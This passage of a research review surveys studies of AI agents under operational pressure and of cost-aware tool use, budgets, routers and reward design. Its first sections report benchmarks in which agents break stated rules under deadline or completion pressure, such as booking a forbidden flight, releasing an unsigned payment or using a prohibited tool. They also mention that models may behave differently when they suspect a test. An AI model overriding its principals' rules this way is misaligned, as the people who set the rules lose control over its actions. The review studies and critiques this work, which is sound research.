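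The agents also had more opportunities to misuse the tool under pressure. The figure without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the final figure covers up to 13 rounds. GPT-4o used the prohibited tool in 4.7% of scenarios in the first round. If it had the same chance in every round, regardless of pressure, it would reach 46% after 13 rounds, which is its actual final figure. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, so it exaggerates the effect of repetition, because a model that declines once will probably decline again in the same scenario. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly shows more misuse than this calculation predicts (77.8% against 39%). Sending 12 neutral messages would be a better control. The scenario files include neutral messages, but the main comparison doesn't use them.

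Misuse did not increase as the deadline approached. For o3, 35% of misuse followed the first and mildest message, and only 1% followed the last and strongest. Nearly 90% of o3's scenarios were still running when the last message arrived, so it led to misuse in only about one scenario in a thousand. GPT-4o's misuse was spread more evenly across the messages.

Agents in the benchmark received messages announcing shorter deadlines, but no clock was running and they had the same number of turns after each message. *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, mistakenly described this as shrinking time or step limits when it reported that agents broke rules more often.

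*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* gives better evidence about time because it compares each of nine tactics separately with a control that has no pressure. An employee might tell the chatbot that a manager has approved, that everyone else breaks the rule, or that a deadline leaves no time to follow it. The paper reports that the deadline was the most effective tactic for every model and at every level of fine. However, the chatbot could not verify the deadline, so this result shows how models respond to a claim about time.

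### Rules that make the task impossible

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, added strict rules to tasks from three existing benchmarks (travel planning, web navigation and tool use) and wrote 50 medical cases of their own. In one task, a traveller has to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent explained that it couldn't meet the request when the wording wasn't urgent, but in the urgent version it checked the trains and then decided to book a flight as an exception.

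The compliance score is the share of applicable rules that the agent follows, averaged over the steps of a task. The agent achieves goal success if it reaches the goal, even by breaking a rule, or if it gives a justified refusal when the task is impossible.

| Model | Compliance, low pressure | Compliance, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
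| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |

Compliance fell under pressure for all five models. Jiang and Tang interpret this as models strategically trading safety for success, but only GPT-4o and Llama reached their goals more often. The other three did worse on both measures, which looks more like general deterioration. In a preliminary test, models also broke more constraints when tasks ran past fifty steps or tools returned random errors, even without urgent messages.

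The high-pressure version can also change which action is right. In one low-pressure medical case, a parent asks for antibiotics for a child with a fever. In the high-pressure case Jiang and Tang pair with it, a patient is deteriorating with no other help available, and the agent overrides a lock to treat them. Many people would think that violation justified, so the comparison mixes the effect of pressure with a difference in stakes.

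### Whether stronger reasoning makes it worse

Jiang and Tang also claim that stronger reasoning speeds the decline, because capable models make arguments for breaking the rule. They had GPT-4o rate these arguments from 0 to 5, and the scores averaged 1.6 for Qwen3-8B and 4.6 for GPT-4o itself. When GPT-4o had to criticize its plan before acting, its drop in compliance grew slightly, from 0.166 to 0.180.

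This is weak evidence. The rating measures how elaborately a model justifies a violation, not how often it commits one. A model that forgets the rule gets a low rating. GPT-4o was still the most compliant of the five under high pressure. It lost 23% of its initial compliance, about the same as the much weaker Qwen3-8B, which lost 24%. Self-criticism made Qwen3-32B's drop in compliance slightly smaller. In PropensityBench, the correlation between a model's general ability and its misuse was only about 0.10.

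The proposed remedy, *pressure isolation*, splits each decision between two model calls. The first condenses the user's messages and the tool errors into a neutral summary, and the second plans from that summary alone. Under high pressure, this raised compliance from 0.468 to 0.558 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.545 to 0.561 for GPT-4o and from 0.328 to 0.354 for Qwen3-32B. Repeating the rules prominently in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's compliance more, to 0.409, but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.511. A summary that leaves out urgency could also leave out the deadline, which the agent needs to choose a tool that fits the time available.

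Jiang and Tang acknowledge that they apply pressure only through text, with nothing real at stake. They regard their results as a lower bound on the risk in practice, but the results could also overstate it. A model that recognizes a test might follow the rules because it expects someone to check, or break them because nobody can get hurt. PropensityBench's strongest time-pressure messages require progress reports every second and offer more than twenty times the usual resources, which could easily reveal that the scenario is a test.

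### Later tests and newer models

No one appears to have independently replicated either experiment on current proprietary models. The leaderboard for Scale AI's *PropensityBench*, last updated in November 2025, lists only the original 12 models. *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) describes pressure as the ratio of remaining work to remaining resources, multiplied by a factor for the user's urgency. The paper presents this formula as conceptual and restates the earlier compliance figures, so it isn't a replication.

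*EAIR* (2026) tested groups of agents that paid compensation to a simulated customer under a quarterly cap of 40 dollars. Each payment was permitted individually, but together they exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The difference of five runs could be chance. If it is real, its cause is hard to identify, because the strong version changed the prompt's wording, the consequences displayed on a dashboard and the manager's warnings all at once. The rate of meeting service targets was 7.3% under both levels of pressure, so the extra violations brought no gain on that measure.

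The best evidence on newer models is *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 open models in November 2026. The agents worked in simulated organizations on 97 assignments they could complete only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacked a signature. In half the runs, the prompt told the agent to keep going until the job was done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

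Pressure to finish raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Where the rule appeared mattered more than the pressure. With pressure to finish and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Almost all the violations of document rules under pressure came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen.

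Lee and colleagues also ran the control that PropensityBench lacks, in which the harness sent only an automated marker when an agent stopped, without an instruction to continue. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without pressure, so extra turns alone don't seem to explain the increase. Half of the additional violations under pressure happened before the harness had sent any reminder, when the agent had only the initial instruction to finish.

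This pressure included no deadline, so a demand to finish can be enough to increase violations. Waiting could not help the agents, because the people who could approve an exception were unavailable until the run ended. Like PropensityBench, the test therefore measures whether an agent will accept failure rather than whether it will wait for a slow but permitted option. In the bridge example, an agent with three hours left should request the engineer's sign-off and wait. With one hour left, it should make the same request and warn that the announcement will be late. An agent is breaking the rule because of time only if it waits in the first case and skips the sign-off in the second.

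## Budget displays, planners and routers

An agent can break a hard budget by accident or on purpose. Developers who can't retrain the model can still change the harness around it. The harness can show the agent how much of its budget is left, check whether its plans fit that budget, or choose some of the tools for it.

### Showing the agent its budget

In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents stopped after about 14 of 100 permitted searches. The group built a display called Budget Tracker, which gives the agent advice at the start of a task for four levels of remaining budget.

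| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied ones | 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise ones | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Under 10% | One call in total, and only if essential | | Answer, or give up |

After each tool result, the harness adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The next table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, the same set of hard web-research questions.

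| Set-up | Limit per tool | Right answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent was about as accurate as with no tracker and a limit of 100, but it made 40.4% fewer searches, opened 19.9% fewer pages and cost 31.3% less. The saving comes from the lower limit, since the agent spent even less at a limit of 10 without the tracker. The tracker improved accuracy at that limit, at a cost of about 64 cents per additional right answer. Raising the limit to 100 without the tracker cost about 2 dollars per additional right answer. Both per-answer figures are rough, because accuracy varied by about a point between repeated runs.

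The tracker also helped Gemini 3 Flash repair software. With a limit of 50 calls per task, it raised the share of 500 tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. With a limit of 70, the gain was smaller, from 63.0% to 70.0%. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, and raising the limit by ten calls raised its success rate by 16 points, so the limit probably cut off many runs before the agent had submitted a repair. The tracker can prevent this by prompting the agent to finish in time, even if it doesn't affect which tools the agent chooses. The web tests don't show whether it affects tool choice either, because Liu and colleagues priced searches and page visits at 0.1 cents each.

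The tracker adds a countdown, advice and extra text, any of which could explain the gains. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to separate the effect of showing agents their budget from the effect of adding text. The agents ran on small open models and corrected faulty programs. After each attempt, the agent received the number of hidden tests its program had passed, and it could try again until it ran out of tokens.

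In the main test, the agent solved 73.5% of tasks without a tight limit and 53.5% with a limit it didn't know about. Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated the limit raised the success rate to 57.9%, but a placebo sentence saying only that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations raised it to 60.7%. The difference between stating the limit and the placebo was −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to 0.7). A countdown after every attempt brought no sizeable benefit either.

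The limit allowed only about two attempts, and the agent had no tools to choose between, so it could do little with information about its budget. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the results for Budget Tracker, but part of the tracker's gain could come from adding text of any kind. In EcoAgent-Bench, where agents could choose between tools, Wu and colleagues found that agents told they had larger budgets spent more but didn't choose better.

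Commercial products now include similar displays. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer can set a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and a countdown shows the model how many remain. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it. If the budget is clearly too small for the task, the model may stop early or refuse to start. The countdown covers the text the model writes and the tool results it reads, but not fees or waiting time. A research tool that runs for 20 minutes and returns one page would therefore use less of the budget than a quick search that returns ten pages. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced alternative in which Anthropic's platform adds up the list price of a session's tokens and pauses the session when the total reaches a cap.

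### Planning and checking with the budget in view

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, BATS, which uses the tracker's numbers when it plans and when it checks answers.

1. The agent sorts the clues in a question into broad ones that can turn up candidates, such as a person's profession, and narrow ones that can only confirm a candidate. It searches on the broad ones first.
2. It keeps a checklist of steps, including failed ones, and records how many calls each step used. This helps it avoid repeating a failed search.
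3. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt compares the answer with every clue and marks each clue as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. If every clue is satisfied, the answer goes on a list of verified answers. If a few clues remain unverifiable, the approach looks sound and enough budget remains, the agent digs deeper. If it finds a contradiction, or can't afford to continue on the same line, it changes course.
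5. After a verified answer or a change of course, the agent starts a new attempt with a short summary of its earlier work.
6. When the budget for any tool runs out, a language model picks the best of the verified answers.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. It made 87 searches per question instead of 14, which raised the cost per question from about $0.10 to about $1.10. Each additional right answer therefore cost about $8. Spending this much is sensible under a hard budget, but not for a user who pays per call and values a right answer at less than $8.

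A version that stops at the first verified answer scored 18.7%. Its score fell to 15.4% without the checking step and to 17.0% without the planning step. On a set of Chinese web questions, this version reached 37% accuracy at about 23 cents per question. Running a plain agent several times and taking the most common answer gave a comparable result but cost more than 50 cents per question.

### Forecasting what a task still needs

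A countdown shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but to decide whether to investigate further, the agent also needs an estimate of how much more the task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether five models could forecast this on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse. Each model first worked through a task with no budget limit. The researchers then replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model for lower and upper bounds on its remaining spending, or a statement that it could not succeed within a given budget.

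A range scores 0 if it does not contain the true figure, and otherwise 1 minus the ratio of its width to the true figure. If the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2, and a range of 500 to 900 scores 0.

The models' ranges usually missed the true figure. The best result was on the warehouse task, where 50.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most search questions (75.8%), but only 23.1% of its ranges were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1%, and 36.5% of its ranges were right.

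Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between a model's success at tasks and its forecasting. In one place they say this number describes the forecast ranges, and in another, predictions of whether the task was feasible. Their published rates for the three tasks with a success measure give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and correct ranges. That correlation depends on the weakest model, Qwen3-235B, which was poor at both. Among the four stronger models, it is close to zero.

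Most of the incorrect forecasts were too low. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping each run the first time the model labels the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings exclude the tokens needed to request a forecast at every step, so a live agent would save less.

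### Checking what a plan will cost

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* uses a separate planner, INTENT, to make the forecast instead of the agent. INTENT checks a tool call before the agent can make it. It was tested on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a collection of tasks for agents that call web services. Each task offered 20 tools at random prices between 5 and 50 units, with a hard budget of 50 units, enough for about two average calls. An answer counted only if the agent stayed within the budget.

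| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Depth-first search, overspending blocked | 0% | 44.9% | 0% | 57.2% |
| BATS, overspending blocked | 0% | 53.0% | 0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

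One task asked for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. An agent that could see the prices bought the cash flow for 38 units, noted that it had 12 left, and then bought the balance sheet for 23. With INTENT, the same task went as follows.

1. The agent proposed the 38-unit call for the cash flow.
2. A small language model wrote a plausible successful result, and the agent continued from there, in simulation, until it was ready to answer. This revealed its plan, which was to buy the cash flow and then the income statement for 11 units.
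3. Another small model estimated each call's chance of giving the agent what it wanted, at 0.35 for the cash flow and 0.97 for the income statement. INTENT assumes that an agent retries until a call succeeds, so it divided each price by the chance of success. The total came to about 121 units.
4. INTENT multiplied the total by a caution setting of 0.5. The result, 60, was above the budget of 50, so the harness blocked the call and showed the agent its planned calls with their prices and chances of success.
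5. The agent proposed a 7-unit tool with a 0.02 chance of success, which INTENT also blocked. It then proposed a 9-unit tool, which INTENT allowed. With the income statement and balance sheet, the total came to 43 units.

The first plan that INTENT blocked would have cost only 49 units if both calls had worked on the first try, as the 38-unit call did in the run without INTENT. INTENT rejected the plan because of the risk of retries. Its formula probably overstates that risk, since an agent may give up or switch tools after a failure. The caution setting partly corrects for this.

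INTENT never overspent because the harness blocks any call that would exceed the budget, regardless of the agent's forecasts. The depth-first search stayed within budget the same way. The forecasts do affect the share of tasks solved, but much of the benefit may come from their simplest part. With GPT-4.1 mini, the full version of INTENT solved 63.8% of tasks, compared with 60.2% when it checked only the next call and simulated nothing further. With each tool's past success rate in place of the predicted chances, it solved 62.7%. A developer with good records of which tools work could therefore get most of the gain without training a predictor.

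INTENT leaves the agent's weights unchanged but needs the price of every tool and a large store of past calls. The researchers trained its small models on about 28,000 successful tool calls and 86,000 labelled steps, drawn from the same family of benchmarks as the test. GPT-4.1 mini both labelled those steps and graded the final answers, which may have favoured INTENT.

The prices were also random, so more expensive tools were no better on average. The test rewards finding a cheap tool that works, but not recognizing when a more accurate tool is worth its price. INTENT allows any plan that fits the budget, so it doesn't weigh a tool's accuracy against its price. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes another planner for hard budgets, which tracks the remaining tool calls and tokens separately.

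### Choosing a provider outside the model

An agent may decide to search the web and leave it to other software to choose which search service handles the request. *NetMCP* (2025) is an early platform for testing such choices, and measures both the expertise of the selected servers and their network latency. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* describes a router that gives each provider the score

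quality / (1 + latency / reference latency),

where the reference latency is a delay chosen by the operator, 1.5 seconds in the experiments. The router predicts quality from the text of the query and keeps a running average of each provider's latency. It adds a bonus for providers whose quality is uncertain, so that it continues to try them. After each call, a small language model grades the result, and the router updates its estimates for the provider it used.

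A common alternative subtracts a penalty for latency. For example, a router choosing between two hypothetical providers might give a weight of 0.4 to quality, measured as the chance of a right answer, and 0.6 to latency, measured as a fraction of 1.5 seconds.

| Provider | Quality | Latency | Score with subtraction | Score with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.15 seconds | 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = **0.02** | 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.18 |
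| Slow | 0.7 | 1.5 seconds | 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.32 | 0.7 / 2 = **0.35** |

The fast provider scores higher under subtraction, even though it is wrong four times in five, and the slow one scores higher under the ratio. A provider that is always wrong scores zero under the ratio, no matter how fast it is.

The problem in this example is more the weights than the subtraction. With these weights, waiting 1.5 seconds counts as much as losing one and a half right answers. If a user valued time that highly, the fast provider would be the right choice. Once the weight on quality exceeds about 0.64, the slow provider scores higher under subtraction too. In the paper's tests, a well-tuned router that used subtraction came within 0.3 points of one that used the ratio on search questions, and within 0.8 points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

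The less accurate provider can also score higher on this ratio. If the fast provider were right 40% of the time, it would score 0.36 and beat the slow one. Ranking by the ratio makes sense for a service with limited capacity and a steady stream of queries, because the ratio then approximates the number of right answers per unit of time. But an agent with one question and ten seconds left should use the slow provider.

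The router's largest gain came on the yes-or-no questions, with three providers that were right 64%, 52% and 12% of the time. The router was 17.5 points more accurate than one based on subtraction that did not use the query, but its average latency was 645 milliseconds, compared with 286. In a similar test without such a weak provider, the lead was only 3.5 points. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by removing a provider that is nearly always wrong.

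Most of the tests used simulated latencies, which did not always match those of the real services. DuckDuckGo was simulated as the fast, weak search provider, but it was the slowest of the three search services when the researchers called them live. Its delays averaged 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, while neither of the others averaged more than 1.7. In a rerun with the measured delays, the ratio router scored 0.582 for quality and the simpler subtraction router scored 0.581.

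### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Effect on the choice of action | Prevents overspending | Needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Tracker | Helps the agent pace its calls | Only with an enforced limit | The limits |
| BATS | Directs calls to more promising leads | Only with an enforced limit | The limits, and questions with clues to check |
| Stopping on a forecast of failure | Ends some hopeless runs sooner | Reduces waste but guarantees nothing | A budget to judge against |
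| INTENT | Steers the agent to affordable tools that work | Yes | Prices and records of past calls |
| Latency-quality router | Picks a provider for each request | No | Interchangeable providers and a way to grade results |

An enforced cap needs the least information, but it can't improve the agent's choices. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the cap cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task, which the cap does not reflect.

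The other remedies help only if they supply what the agent lacks. A countdown helps an agent that can plan but has lost track of how much of its budget it has used. It wouldn't have helped the agents that kept searching after judging a source useless. An enforced stopping rule worked better for them. An agent that weighs costs well but doesn't know its chances of success needs to be told them, as Qwen3-8B did in the box game. INTENT can supply them only for tools with a record of past use, so it doesn't help with new tools.

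The router comes closest to a real choice between fast and slow tools, because its providers differ in both speed and accuracy. But it selects a provider only once per request, before any result comes back, so it can't try the fast provider and escalate if the answer looks doubtful. Escalating requires a cascade, a trained orchestrator or the agent's own judgement.

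## Training agents to weigh cost

A developer who can retrain the model can try to build the judgement into the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The methods below all use some version of GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

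advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it ran a needless search first. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that such training gives the agent no reason to avoid unnecessary calls. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each call, but the penalty has to be the right size.

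### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each call to a slow tool deducts *λ* points (the numbers are invented). The tool raises the agent's accuracy from 95% to 97% on easy questions and from 10% to 80% on hard ones. If *λ* is below 0.02, the agent earns the most by calling the tool on every question, just as it would with no penalty. If *λ* is above 0.70, it earns the most by never calling the tool. Only a penalty between these values gives the agent a reason to tell easy questions from hard ones.

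The same penalty can also be too strong early in training and reasonable later. An untrained agent may use the tool so badly that it raises accuracy on hard questions only from 10% to 25%. A penalty of 0.3 would push the agent to stop calling the tool, and it would then get no more practice. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may produce agents that avoid tools altogether.

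An agent may make fewer harmful tool calls because it calls tools less often, not because its judgement has improved. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a model trained without access to a tool for enlarging parts of an image later made fewer harmful calls, mainly because it had almost stopped calling the tool. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both helpful and harmful calls. When *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) also rewarded tool use, the share of attempts with at least one call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy barely improved.

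With GRPO, even a small cost penalty can strongly affect training. If every attempt in a group is right, the rewards differ only by cost, and dividing by their standard deviation turns a tiny penalty into a full-sized training signal. If some attempts are wrong, the reward difference between right and wrong answers is much larger than the penalty. A small penalty therefore has the most effect on questions the agent already answers reliably, where saving money is safest. Some training programs lose this benefit because they discard groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

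Other researchers penalize or reward only certain calls. *Spurious Tool Use* has a small language model judge whether each call was necessary and penalizes those that weren't. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some extra calls, so a task that needs four calls has no penalty until the seventh. *ToolVision* (2026) first has the model attempt each question 16 times without tools and 8 times with them, and rewards tool use only on questions where the tools helped. None of these rules compares a call's benefit with its cost, and a call needed for a right answer can still cost more than the answer is worth.

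### Training on price, time and preference

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, November 2025) trained Qwen3-8B as an *orchestrator*, a model that solves a task by calling search tools, a code interpreter and other language models, some much larger than itself.

Existing models strongly favored particular models when delegating in this role. Over three benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 called GPT-5 an average of 6.2 times per task and all the other models combined only once. GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini an average of 5.6 times per task and itself 2.7 times. In a pilot test on 300 questions, untrained Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, despite instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost.

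For each training attempt, the program records whether the answer was right, the price, the time taken and the number of calls to each tool. It rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 within the group of attempts, with the cheapest and fastest attempts getting 1 for price and time. It then adds up these values, weighted by a user's preferences. An attempt with a wrong answer scores zero. The weights vary between tasks, and the prompt describes the preference in words. One user, for example, wants to avoid outside services because the company's server holds confidential data.

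The rescaling removes information about how large a saving is. In a group whose attempts cost between 10 and 12 cents, the 12-cent attempt gets 0 for price, the same as a 2-dollar attempt in a group that ranges from 10 cents to 2 dollars. The orchestrator can learn which option is cheaper, but the reward contains no fixed exchange rate between dollars and accuracy.

The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), FRAMES (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (simulated customer service). Cost and time are averages per question over the first two benchmarks.

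| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools only | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, tools and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, tools and models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B untrained, tools and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 | 18.3 |
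| Qwen3-8B trained, tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The two Qwen3-8B rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same base model and tools. Training cut the cost by two-thirds and raised every score by 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points. GPT-5 tended to delegate to GPT-5-mini, which saved money but greatly reduced accuracy. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is less certain, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

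One experiment compared systems at equal cost by varying the maximum number of turns from 10 to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam. Every system improved as it spent more, and the trained orchestrator scored highest at any given cost. The experiment doesn't show whether the orchestrator would choose different tools under a tight budget.

### Counting cost only when the answer is right

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters either to answer a question itself or to call models from a pool of 12. The reward is

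success × (*K* − *λC*),

where success is 1 or 0, *K* is a fixed bonus, *C* the total cost and *λ* the strength of the penalty. The router can't earn anything by giving up cheaply, because every wrong answer earns zero. For the same reason, it loses nothing by spending heavily on a question it will get wrong anyway. ToolOrchestra's reward has the same weakness.

Qian and colleagues trained one router at each of three penalty strengths. On the GPQA science questions, the strongest penalty cut the cost by about 70% compared with the middle one, but accuracy fell from 71.7% to 60.6%. This is a mild form of the failure in which a strong penalty discourages useful calls. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the middle penalty gave both the lowest cost and the highest accuracy. They suggest that extreme penalties make training less predictable, but with only one router per setting, ordinary variation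 between training runs could also explain the pattern.

Training raised the accuracy of the router's middle version from 39% to 73%, on a simple average over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, and cut its cost by 39%. But GPT-5-nano, a cheap commercial model without router training, scored 71% in the same role at little more than half the trained router's cost. A developer might do nearly as well by choosing a better model as by training one.

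The router also didn't learn to escalate. Qian and colleagues had hoped it would switch models when an intermediate result looked poor, but it learned to pick a model based on the question and pass on the answer. They attribute this to the limited exploration in current training methods. Their set-up may also have contributed, since it allowed at most three turns and they had disabled longer chains of calls to save money.

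### Comparing alternatives from the same point

A long task may cost a lot because of one bad decision, and a single reward at the end doesn't identify which one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, address this by returning to a decision and trying alternatives from there. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, divides it into steps and assigns each step to one of two models, called executors. During training, the program keeps everything up to a chosen decision and generates several different continuations. Each decision then gets a cost score,

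(average cost of the alternatives − its own cost) / standard deviation of their costs.

If three alternatives use 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, their scores are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. All three share the same earlier steps, so those steps can't affect the comparison.

The program standardizes the scores for cost and correct answers separately before combining them, and gives cost a tenth of the weight. Even so, removing the cost score raised token use by 24% to 82%, depending on the type of task, and slightly lowered accuracy. When the researchers combined the raw scores first and then standardized the total, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points. The effect of a cost penalty therefore depends on how it is combined with the other score as well as on its weight.

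The orchestrator's choice of executor changed during training in a way that depended on the task.

| Benchmark | Calls to the cheaper executor, start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 59% | 75% |
| GAIA (web research) | 62% | 77% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 55% | 32% |

The orchestrator's shift towards the more expensive executor on ALFWorld suggests that it learned where the extra cost was worthwhile. If it had learned only to reduce cost, it would have used the cheaper executor more on all three benchmarks.

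Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to difficulty, but the system moved towards the cheaper executor on GAIA, the much harder benchmark, where it solved only 20.5% of tasks compared with 70.2% on ALFWorld. A better explanation is that the expensive executor helped more on ALFWorld. In the sample configuration in the paper's appendix, both executors are Qwen2.5-7B, but the expensive one can read twice as much text at once. That could help an agent keep track of a long series of household actions but add little on a short mathematics problem. The shares are for whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the orchestrator can identify the individual questions that need the expensive executor.

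### Rewarding an agent for using its time

The model that Ma and colleagues trained with time limits learned from a reward based on the clock. In this method, Timely-RL, a late answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer on time earns 0.1. On reasoning questions, a right answer after *t* seconds, with a limit of *T*, earns

0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 × sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*).

Suppose the limit is 60 seconds. An agent that gives the right answer after 6 seconds has used a tenth of its time, so the sine is 0.156 and the reward is 0.66. If it gives the same answer after 54 seconds, the sine is 0.988 and the reward is 0.995. The agent therefore earns about 50% more reward for giving the same answer 48 seconds later.

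The bonus can outweigh accuracy. A method that takes 54 seconds and is right only 63% of the time has the same expected reward as one that is always right after 6 seconds. The bonus is the opposite of a cost penalty, and it would be a poor reward for an agent whose user is waiting. It makes more sense for the text adventure games in the same training, where an agent can usually score more by playing longer. The sine also flattens near the limit, so waiting from 54 to 60 seconds adds only 0.005, which gives the agent little reason to risk being late.

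The trained model does not always use all the time allowed. In one recorded run, it had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder, solved the problem, checked the timer and answered after 1.36 seconds. Its reasoning grew longer as the time limit increased, while the untrained Qwen models' reasoning hardly changed. But training directly rewarded longer reasoning, so the increase is weak evidence that the model had learned when more thinking would help.

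Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate a larger model that solved problems with a timer. This table shows, for each stage, the share of answers on time when the limit was 75% of the model's normal solving time.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
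| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The AIME figures correspond to 14 and 16 problems out of 30, so Timely-RL added two problems. Its clearer benefit was preserving what the model had learned by imitation, whereas ordinary GRPO, which had no time limit, undid much of it.

### Crediting a call that changed the answer

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards tool calls according to whether they helped. The agents answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. During training, the agent must answer just before using the tool and again after considering the result. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The second score minus the first is 2 if using the tool corrected the answer, −2 if it spoiled a right answer and 0 if it made no difference.

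The program also determines which parts of the attempt receive credit or blame for the final answer. A tool call gets no credit if the agent already had the right answer before making it. If the agent was wrong both before and after the call, the call gets no blame, so that failures on hard questions don't discourage tool use. If the call turns a right answer into a wrong one, the program assigns blame to the call and the reasoning after it, but not to the correct reasoning before it.

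Half the difference between the two scores, averaged over many attempts, is the gain in accuracy from using the tool. If a right answer is worth 1, this gain is the value of information before subtracting anything for the time and money the call takes. TACO never makes that subtraction, so a call that helps one time in a hundred and never does harm has a positive average value, whether it takes a second or ten minutes.

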